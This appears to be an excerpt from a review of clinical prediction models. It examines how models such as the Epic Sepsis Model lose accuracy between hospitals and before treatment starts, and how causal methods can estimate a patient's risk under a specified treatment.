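A(s, s) − A(s, t) = [A(s, s) − A(t, t)] + [A(t, t) − A(s, t)]

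The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the hospitals. The second is the accuracy that hospital t loses by using the imported model instead of a local one.

| Transfer | At home | Away | Local model | Apparent loss | Loss against local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, eICU to MIMIC-IV | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.824 | −0.020 | 0.055 |
| Any kidney injury, first health system to another | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

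The sepsis model from the transatlantic study appeared to improve in Boston only because patients there were easier to rank, and a local model did clearly better. The kidney model lost more than twice as much accuracy as it appeared to.

A drop in score between hospitals can also overstate how much accuracy a model loses by being moved. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* describes a model for patients on continuous dialysis that scored 0.835 at one Los Angeles hospital group, UCLA, and 0.633 at another, Cedars-Sinai. But a model trained at Cedars-Sinai also did better at UCLA than at Cedars-Sinai. Patients at Cedars-Sinai were apparently harder for either model to rank, so some of the 0.20 drop was not caused by moving the model.

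Comparison with a local model is an imperfect measure of how much accuracy an imported model has lost. At a small hospital, the local model may be poor for lack of data, which makes the imported model look better than it is. Some of the local model's accuracy may also come from local ordering habits, in which case part of the measured loss reflects patterns that nobody would want an imported model to use. The comparison also can't correct for a change in the outcome definition. If Berlin's sepsis label identifies different patients from Boston's, a model trained in Berlin will learn the Berlin label and outperform the Boston model there for that reason alone.

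The evidence conflicts on whether the difference between two hospitals' patients predicts the loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues found only a weak relation in their ten American hospitals. Song and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the drop in AUROC and a measure of how far the kidney model's most important variables differed between sites. However, each of their correlations uses data from only five hospitals, and they chose the number of variables that gave the best fit. The relation is probably not due to chance, because they got correlations above 0.9 for 16 of 18 models when they varied the training site and method.

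Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied calibration instead, in patients from six surgical centres in America, Europe and Japan whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver. The more two centres differed in patients and outcomes, the worse a model developed at one was calibrated at the other. Like van Amsterdam, they conclude that a successful test at another hospital may only mean that the hospitals were similar. This could explain some of the successes above, including those of the two kidney models.

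They also analysed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy. Calibration worsened with distance in both groups (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.74), so differences in how often centres gave chemotherapy can't be the whole explanation. Differences in which patients each centre chose for chemotherapy, or in the rest of their care, could still contribute.

The strongest hint that local practice can make a model less accurate comes from children's hospitals. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models built on data from many institutions did much worse at one hospital, although models built there with the same method and data elements did very well. The paper suggests a likely reason for the loss, which is that the outcome was where the child received care,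 and that depends on free beds, nurses and local protocols as well as on illness. It did not measure how much each factor contributed, and the local models could also have gained from differences in patients or records.

No study here isolates treatment practice as the cause of a loss of accuracy. Doing so would require something like a hospital that changed one treatment rule while its patients, equipment and record system stayed the same, or records detailed enough to adjust for all other differences. Schulam and Saria could change the treatment policy alone because their patients were simulated.

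## The Epic Sepsis Model, tested across hospitals and before treatment

Many hospitals use the same commercial prediction models, so researchers can compare how one model performs at different hospitals. One such model is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of the hospital record software supplied by the American company Epic Systems. Dutta and colleagues describe it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

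### Version 1

Epic released version 1 of the sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Epic fitted the weights to 405,000 encounters (hospital stays or visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and every hospital that installed the model used the same weights. The predictors include antibiotics. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and Epic suggested alerting staff at a threshold between 5 and 8.

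Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied training data, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases and about 1 in 38 of the flagged stays.

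Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital would do first. It added, reasonably, that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and changing the threshold does not affect AUROC.

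The definition of sepsis better explains the gap. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 test that also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

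Accuracy also varied widely between hospitals in a single study. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) tested version 1 on more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures that Lyons's team gave Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The two lowest AUROCs came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4% to 5% did.

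The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. This is plausible, but hospitals with sicker patients may also test and treat them differently, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the two explanations.

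A fixed model can also produce a different number of alerts when its patients change. Alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when the covid-19 pandemic began, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients (*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Healthcare Purchasing News, 2021).

### Accuracy before treatment begins

Clinicians often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, and an alert after treatment has started gives them little new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores produced after treatment had started. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

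The study treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had begun to act. In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The earliest order was usually for the lactate test.

For each stay, the researchers used the highest score up to a cut-off time, because a hospital's alert goes off as soon as any score reaches the threshold. They then moved the cut-off earlier.

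| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 does not measure how well the model predicts sepsis, because it includes scores from patients who already had it. It does show how much timing matters, since the same model can perform above Epic's published range or far below it on the same patients. At the earliest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so flagging patients at random would have worked about as well.

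Kamran and colleagues also used each kind of order separately as the cut-off. AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis, and 0.61 before fluids. The fluids cut-off removed few scores, because only about 29% of the sepsis stays had a fluid order and it typically came a few minutes after the patient had met the criteria. The result for fluids is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't depend on them.

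An earlier cut-off also leaves a model with less information. Patients with sepsis typically had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To check whether this explained the drop in performance, the researchers divided the sepsis stays into five groups by the number of orders available. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

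They also built a simple regression model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that more than half of the Epic model's loss of 0.15 came from predicting earlier with less data. The other 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model depended on signs of clinicians' suspicion.

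Using each patient's highest score probably lowered both models' results. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while the others typically stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances of a high score. Suppose a model produces a random number every hour. If a patient with sepsis has 8 hours of scores and a patient without it has 72, the highest of the 80 scores belongs to the patient with sepsis 8 times in 80, for an AUROC of 0.10. If the patient without sepsis goes home after 4 hours, the AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67, even though the scores are still random. Real scores change more slowly, so the distortion is smaller, but an AUROC of 0.47 doesn't necessarily mean that the model rated patients with sepsis as healthier than the rest.

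### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of by billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Besides the usual test, they repeated Kamran and colleagues' check by counting only scores generated before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

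| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
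| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians' first orders. For patients the model correctly flagged before those orders, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead.

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't use another's. Michigan had to alert staff at a score of 14 to catch the same share of sepsis cases that Emory caught at 37. If Michigan used 37, it would miss many more cases.

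The model was least accurate at Michigan and Oregon, which contributed only large referral hospitals. More of their sepsis cases began after patients had left the emergency department, and Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that these cases are harder to predict. Version 1 had shown a similar pattern in the nine-hospital study, so neither the redesign nor the retraining removed it.

The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no result for a complete blood count, a routine test of blood cells. Without that result, the model's scores in the first hour are unreliable and Epic recommends ignoring them, so these patients had no usable score. If they count as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

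This calculation may be too harsh. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so staff had probably already recognised many of the patients who met it so quickly. But the share of patients without usable scores also depends on how fast a hospital draws blood and runs the test. A slower laboratory would increase that share, and a study like this one would exclude those patients when measuring accuracy.

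### One score per stay or every score

The AUROCs in the table are encounter-level results, which count a patient as flagged if any score before onset reaches the threshold. A prediction-level analysis instead checks whether sepsis begins within a set number of hours after each score. Using a four-hour limit, Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis in that time, so staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

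*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap when it tested version 2 of the model, without local retraining, on 31,951 encounters at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC fell from 0.86 with one score per encounter to 0.62 at the prediction level, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

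They argue that the encounter-level method is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they had counted only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which hid any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically left after 4.7 hours, so they had few chances of a high score. Length of stay can therefore raise an encounter-level AUROC in a study with many short emergency visits, though it probably lowered the results for the admitted patients in Kamran and colleagues' study.

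Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after each one to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis muted the alerts that would have come closer to onset.

The retrained models did much better than 0.62 at the prediction level, but local retraining may not explain the whole difference. The two studies' prediction-level figures are hard to compare because Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and under this method, giving every patient a higher score soon after arrival does not improve a model's result.

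### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 local encounters, using Sepsis-3 as the outcome. They tested it without showing the scores to clinicians, so its alerts could not prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 label. Alerts at the four health systems could have prompted these cultures and antibiotics, although sepsis rates there stayed the same after version 2 replaced version 1.

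| Definition | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Typical time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital quality reporting | 0.94 | 0.16 | 5.8 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 4.1 hours |
| Disease surveillance | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.7 hours |

The model ranked patients best under the quality-reporting definition, although it was trained to predict Sepsis-3. This may be because the quality-reporting definition uses signs of inflammation and organ failure, many of which are directly available to the model. It also dates onset the latest, which gives the scores more time to rise. The definitions rank differently on precision-recall, partly because Sepsis-3 produced the most cases.

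The definition of sepsis also affects how the model performs when tested only on scores from before treatment. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUROC when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had dated Sepsis-3 onset by the culture or the antibiotics, so a cut-off at those orders could remove hardly any scores. Under the quality-reporting definition, which doesn't use these orders to date onset, AUROC fell slightly.

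Using only scores from before the first lactate order, which is not part of Sepsis-3, reduced AUROC to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there was no significant degradation before clinicians recognised sepsis. A fall of 0.14 seems too large for that description, though lost information about doctors' suspicions may not explain all of it. The area under the precision-recall curve also rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the mix of patients in the analysis had changed too.

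The choice of patients affects the AUROC about as much as the definition of sepsis does. In this study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, which probably raised the AUROC, as emergency patients did for Sepsis Watch. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Version 1 scored 0.63 among admitted patients at Michigan, so 0.75 is the fairer comparison, although the definitions of sepsis still differ.

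Even a model that predicted Sepsis-3 perfectly might give its warnings too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2's typical warning came only 1.9 hours before that point at Emory and 4.2 hours before it at MetroHealth. Sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward, so the true gap between when clinicians would treat and when the model warns may be smaller.

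### How much of the improvement came from the model

In their 2026 meta-analysis, Patel and colleagues combined three studies of version 1 of the sepsis model and estimated an average AUROC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. The average rests on less evidence than its 922,754 encounters suggest, because nine of its eleven results come from the nine-hospital study and the other two come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods. Almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the model's performance at any one hospital.

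In a statement to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies in the review had tested its first-generation models. It also pointed to the results from the four health systems and said that the current model can be retrained locally. The reply is correct about the sepsis model, but in August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, while 95 were using version 2.

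The best evidence that version 2 is better comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues, who ran both versions on the same encounters. Version 1's AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at all four health systems, both on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria and on those made before clinicians recognized sepsis. Differences in patients or definitions cannot explain this improvement, because they were the same for both versions. Such differences can explain part of the much larger gap between the AUROC of 0.47 in the 2024 study and 0.80 or more in the 2026 study.

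It is less clear why version 2 is better, because Epic changed several things at once. It replaced the regression with trees and trained the new model on Sepsis-3, the definition the researchers then used to test it. The hospitals also retrained version 2, but not version 1, on their own patients. Local retraining may not account for most of the gain, since Tuttle and colleagues' model had an encounter-level AUROC of 0.86 without it. But they studied different hospitals, and version 1 had reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems.

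It is also unclear how much version 2 still depends on clinicians' decisions. Wong, Currey and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as a predictor as one possible reason for version 1's poor results, and write that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about the model's methods. But according to Dutta and colleagues, version 2's inputs still include procedures and the medications patients receive. None of these studies retrained version 2 without those inputs, or compared its original and retrained forms on the same patients.

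## Predicting risk under a specified treatment

A sepsis model would still estimate the factual risk even if its inputs left out antibiotics and other medications. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs P(Yᵃ = 1 | x), the risk if every patient with traits x received treatment a.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients on a ward have identical records. Doctors think 500 of them look well and 500 look ill, but don't record it. Without treatment, 10% of the patients who look well and 40% of those who look ill would die. Treatment halves both risks. Doctors give it to 20% of the patients who look well and 80% of those who look ill, so 500 patients receive it.

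| Risk of death | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Factual risk | 165 deaths among 1,000 patients | 16.5% |
| Among patients who received treatment | 85 deaths among 500 | 17% |
| Among patients who did not | 80 deaths among 500 | 16% |
| If every patient received treatment | Average of 5% and 20% | 12.5% |
| If no patient received treatment | Average of 10% and 40% | 25% |

The treatment halves the risk of death, but it appears slightly harmful in the records because doctors gave it mostly to patients who were already more likely to die. The treatment effect is the difference between the last two rows, 12.5 percentage points. Patients may want to know both risks and not just the difference, since a fall from 25% to 12.5% and one from 90% to 77.5% could lead to different choices.

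"Risk without treatment" is too vague to estimate. According to *Risk-based decision making* (2023), researchers need to specify the patients and care setting, when the decision is made, the treatment options and their duration, and the outcome and how far ahead to predict it.

*Prediction meets causal inference*, by van Geloven and colleagues, uses data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis to show that a question about prognosis can have several true answers, depending on how the prediction accounts for transplants. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine, the ten-year risk of death was about 43% if transplants continued as before and 59% to 62% if nobody received one. The risk of dying before getting a transplant was 34%.

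### What has to be true of the records

Two steps connect the risk under a specified treatment to the outcomes in hospital records:

P(Yᵃ = 1 | x) = P(Yᵃ = 1 | x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | x, A = a)

The first equality requires no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with the same x, those who received a must be no more or less likely to do badly under a than the others. The second requires consistency, meaning that the recorded outcome of a patient who received a is the outcome that a would produce. Positivity is also necessary, because the right-hand side is undefined if no patients with that x received a.

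Consistency fails when one entry in the record covers several treatments. Schulam and Saria distinguish three kinds of dialysis in their intensive care data. If the record said only "dialysis", the estimated risk would apply to the source hospital's mixture of the three and could be wrong for a hospital that mostly used one of them. Consistency also fails if the record shows an order that nobody carried out.

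Positivity fails when a protocol leaves doctors no choice. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, give the example of a hospital that starts dialysis whenever creatinine exceeds a fixed value. A model will still estimate these patients' risk without dialysis, but as Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations*, that estimate is pure extrapolation. The problem can be less obvious when a treatment has many parts. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) cites an audit of 945,707 patient-hours in the Boston records, in which some components of treatment, such as the settings of a dialysis circuit, always occurred together, so nobody can learn from those records what changing one of them alone would do.

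The invented ward violates the condition of no unmeasured confounding, because the doctors' impression of severity affects treatment, predicts death and is missing from the record. Feng and colleagues list similar gaps in real records, including family preferences and informal judgements of frailty.

Researchers can look for violations of positivity by counting patients, but no calculation on the ward's records would reveal the confounding. Suppose that doctors on a second ward choose at random whom to treat, and that the treatment there actually raises the risk of death from 16% to 17%. The two wards would have indistinguishable records, although the first should treat every patient and the second should treat none.

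Randomly assigning treatment removes confounding by design. But in *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven and colleagues note that trials tend to be small and have strict eligibility rules, which makes them poorly suited to building a prediction model. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) describes two ways around this. Researchers can take the treatment effect from trials and add it to a model built on records, or they can estimate both the model and the treatment effect from the records.

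### Estimating the risk from records

Suppose the ward's nurses begin to chart whether each patient looks ill, written l. Researchers can then model the outcome with both l and the treatment as inputs, set the treatment to a for everybody, and average over the patients:

P(Yᵃ = 1 | x) = Σₗ P(l | x) P(Y = 1 | x, l, a)

This gives a risk without treatment of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%, which is correct. If l were missing, the same method would give 16%.

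A model built only on treated patients still needs l, and it has no data on the alternative. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 of the studies was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Inverse probability weighting models the doctors' choices instead of the outcome. Each patient is given a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. On the ward, 80% of patients who look well go untreated, so each of those 400 counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. Only 20% of those who look ill go untreated, so each of those 100 counts as five. The weighted group has 500 patients of each kind, as the ward does. There were 40 deaths in each untreated group, so the weighted total is 40 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 =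 250 deaths, or 25%. Researchers can fit a model to the weighted patients using x alone, so the finished tool doesn't need the nurses' impression. The weakness of weighting is that rare choices get huge weights, so that a patient who had a 1% chance of their treatment counts as 100 people.

Some newer machine learning methods compress each patient's data into a summary that predicts the outcome but reveals little about the treatment. Tang and colleagues derive a bound that explains why this might help. The less patients' data reveal about their treatment, the less a model's error across all treatments can exceed its error on the treatments patients received. The derivation assumes no unmeasured confounding, so a better summary cannot make up for a clinician's impression that was never recorded.

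### Treatment that changes over time

In septic shock, doctors adjust drugs over hours as the patient responds. If blood pressure is low in the morning, they give a drug to raise it. The pressure at noon then affects both the afternoon dose and the patient's chance of survival. If researchers ignore the noon pressure, their estimate of how the afternoon dose affects survival will be confounded.

Adding the noon pressure as an ordinary predictor causes a different error. If the morning drug saves lives by raising blood pressure, treated and untreated patients with the same noon pressure will have similar risks, and the drug will look useless. It may even look harmful, because a patient who reached that pressure without the drug probably had a milder illness to begin with. A doctor making the prediction in the morning also cannot use the noon pressure, because it has not been measured yet.

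Policymakers can mistake a model's predictions for causal effects. In a British model of covid-19 deaths, built on records of more than 17 million adults, current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues think this probably happened because the model also included respiratory diseases that smoking can cause. The model's developers had warned against interpreting its figures causally, but policymakers in France almost excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

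Weighting can use the noon pressure without holding it fixed. At each decision, researchers estimate the chance of the treatment given everything recorded so far. They then weight each patient by

w = 1 / Πₜ P(aₜ | history up to t)

and fit a model that includes the morning's predictors and the treatments but not the noon pressure. Statisticians call this a marginal structural model. Weights can also correct the basic form of censoring at treatment, by giving more weight to similar patients who remain untreated, provided the record contains the reasons for treatment.

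A third method, g-computation, models how each measurement depends on what came before. Researchers then simulate patients over time, replacing the doctors' choices with the specified treatment.

Van Geloven and colleagues estimated the kidney patients' risk without a transplant in four ways, two of them with weights based on other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. For the 50-year-old, all four results fell between 59% and 62%. This agreement is little evidence against confounding, because surgeons presumably choose fitter patients in ways that these three measurements don't capture. If so, all four estimates are too high.

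### Separating the patient's course from the treatment policy

Schulam and Saria's method handles measurements and treatments at irregular times. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates which curves the patient's course is likely to follow, given the measurements so far.

One method models a hospital record as a series of events and splits the probability of each event, given the patient's history, into three parts. The first covers when something happens and whether it is a measurement or a treatment, and the second covers which treatment the doctor chooses. These two parts describe the hospital's practices. The third part, a Gaussian process, covers the value of a measurement and includes a response to each earlier treatment. To predict the risk without treatment, researchers keep the Gaussian process and set all future treatments to none.

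To predict risk under a specified treatment, we must assume that treatment choices don't depend on unrecorded signs of how the patient will fare. We must also assume that, given the recorded history, the timing of a measurement is unrelated to its value. The second assumption is doubtful in a hospital where doctors order a blood test at 4 am because a patient looks worse.

The simulation in which an ordinary model's scores changed with the treatment policy also tested this method. Each simulated patient had a severity measurement that declined, declined and then levelled off, or stayed stable over 24 hours. Treatment improved it for two hours. Of the three training policies, A and B satisfied the method's assumptions and C violated them. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers knew who would have deteriorated without treatment and used this to calculate AUROC.

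| Policy in training | Ordinary model: average change in score from A | Ordinary model: AUROC | Counterfactual model: average change in score from A | Counterfactual model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.853 | 0 | 0.872 |
| B | 8.3 points | 0.832 | 0.1 points | 0.872 |
| C | 16.2 points | 0.806 | 12.8 points | 0.829 |

The counterfactual model hardly changed between A and B, as its theory predicts. It lost most of this stability under policy C, and its ranking of patients changed even more than the ordinary model's. The simulation was also favourable because the researchers generated the data with the same kind of model they fitted.

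They then applied the method to 428 intensive care patients with abnormal creatinine. For one patient who had gone untreated and had not improved, the method predicted that daily dialysis would have lowered creatinine. The prediction is plausible, but nobody could check it, because the data contained only what happened without dialysis.

### Preventive treatment over several visits

Models that take treatment effects from trials depend less on doctors' recorded reasons for treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* uses this method to predict heart attack and stroke from the British records of four million people. Its example is an invented patient, Jane, who is 65 and has diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140.

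Like the New Zealand model, an ordinary model wrongly estimates that blood pressure tablets raise risk, giving Jane a ten-year risk of 17.7% with them and 15.3% without. Fixing the tablets' effect at its value from trials corrects this, giving 12.8% with them and 17.3% without.

Suppose Jane takes the tablets and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The corrected model now gives a risk of 11.1% with tablets and 15.0% without. It has counted the benefit twice, once through the tablets and again through the lower blood pressure they caused. The paper's solution is to keep using her blood pressure from before treatment, which gives a risk of 13.0% with tablets and 17.5% without at both visits.

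This becomes awkward when a patient could also take statins, lose weight or change their diet. Another version of the model therefore represents each intervention by its effects on blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index, and uses published evidence to fix the effects of those three on risk. This version can handle many interventions but is less well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and observed risk of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the simpler models.

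The final version combines an ordinary prediction model, which estimates the risk at the first visit under current treatment, with a causal model that adjusts this estimate for later changes. The average gap returns to 0.1 points. Jane's estimated risk starts at 16.9% and would fall to 10.7% if tablets lowered her blood pressure to 120.

These calibration figures are less impressive than they look. The median age in the data was about 35, so most people's risk was low and left little room for large errors. More importantly, the researchers used the same assumed treatment effects to build the causal models and to construct the outcomes for testing them. The figures therefore show how well those models predict risk if those effects are right. A separate check that used weighting instead suggested that the two-component model was miscalibrated, but a few patients accounted for most of the total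 weight, and the same approach got the direction of treatment effects wrong.

The method also requires keeping the data from Jane's first visit indefinitely. It treats every later change in her risk factors as the effect of an intervention, although blood pressure can rise with age.

### Simulated patient timelines

Some recent models learn to continue a patient's record the way a language model continues a text. They predict the next entry, such as a blood result, a drug order or a discharge, add it to the record and repeat. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains how this produces a risk estimate. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, the estimated risk of readmission is 60%.

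*EHR-MPC* (2026), a system for choosing sepsis treatments, uses such a model to compare them. It inserts the entries for a proposed treatment, generates what follows and presents the result as a counterfactual trajectory. This estimates what usually follows such entries in the records. On the invented ward, adding the treatment to a patient's record would raise the predicted risk of death from 16% to 17%. Inserting a treatment and simulating forward is a form of g-computation, so it predicts outcomes under that treatment correctly only if the conditions for g-computation hold.

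These models also reproduce doctors' past habits. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained one on records from a Tokyo hospital and edited the blood results of covid-19 patients. When they raised a marker of inflammation, the model simulated more prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir. When they raised creatinine, it simulated fewer, as expected, because guidelines at the time advised caution in patients with poor kidney function. The researchers judged the simulations by whether they matched known clinical patterns. A model that confused the effects of treatment with the reasons for it could pass that test, because the records contain those patterns.

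*TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, using a model trained on data from 127,332 intensive care patients in Massachusetts. Across 19 prediction tasks, the model's average AUROC was 0.836, about the same as the 0.834 of the best model trained specifically for those tasks. The researchers then inserted drug orders whose effects doctors know.

After a high potassium reading, an order for insulin, which lowers potassium, raised the predicted chance of a reading below 5.5 mmol/L by 1.8 percentage points. An order for potassium chloride, which adds potassium, raised that chance by 1.3 points. A doctor who orders potassium after a high reading may have reason to think the reading is wrong, perhaps because damaged blood cells leaked potassium into the sample. The model could have learned this association from the records without learning what the drug does. An order for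 norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, also lowered the predicted chance of an adequate pressure.

The model did better on side effects. Insulin raised the predicted chance of dangerously low blood sugar by 3.1 points, while the other drugs in that test raised it by at most 0.6. Side effects are less confounded because doctors rarely order a drug for them. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should have no effect on the measurements tested, barely changed the predictions. The model had therefore learned something about drugs, but it failed on the effects for which doctors prescribe them, which matter most for choosing a treatment.

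Simpler methods did no better. A standard outcome model trained on the same records got the direction of the effect wrong for both insulin and norepinephrine, with much larger errors. Weighting also got the direction wrong for insulin, though its estimate was very uncertain because both choices were plausible in only 113 stays. The errors therefore seem to come mainly from information missing from the records.

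Lyu and colleagues also compared their model's predictions with the results of two trials. The predictions were consistent with one trial, which found no effect on deaths. However, no drug order in either comparison changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points, so the model may have been insensitive to drug orders. In the other trial, dexamethasone reduced the death rate of ventilated covid-19 patients by about a third, whereas the model predicted a reduction of about 5%.

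The best evidence for simulated treatment comes from outside hospital records. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from more than 15,000 closely measured research volunteers and compared its predictions with 41 results from published trials. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in all 41, and its estimates fell within the trial's margin of error in 30. It did much better than the intensive care model, though a small trial's margin of error can be wide enough to include a poor estimate.

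One plausible reason for Lutsker and colleagues' success is that the volunteers were measured in detail on a research schedule, regardless of what their doctors thought. Their treatments and habits also changed more slowly than drugs do in intensive care, where a doctor may act within minutes on information that is never recorded. The success is therefore weak evidence that a similar model trained on routine hospital records would work.

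### Are plain predictions safer?

Researchers cannot rule out unmeasured confounding, but they can compare plain predictions directly with patients' outcomes, so plain predictions might seem safer.

Van Geloven and colleagues reply that plain predictions also rest on a strong assumption, that treatment policy will stay the same. Nobody can test this assumption in advance, and a doctor who uses the prediction to change treatment makes it false. On the invented ward, the factual risk is 16.5%, but the risk without treatment is 25%. A doctor who reads the first figure as the second is assuming that past treatment made no difference.

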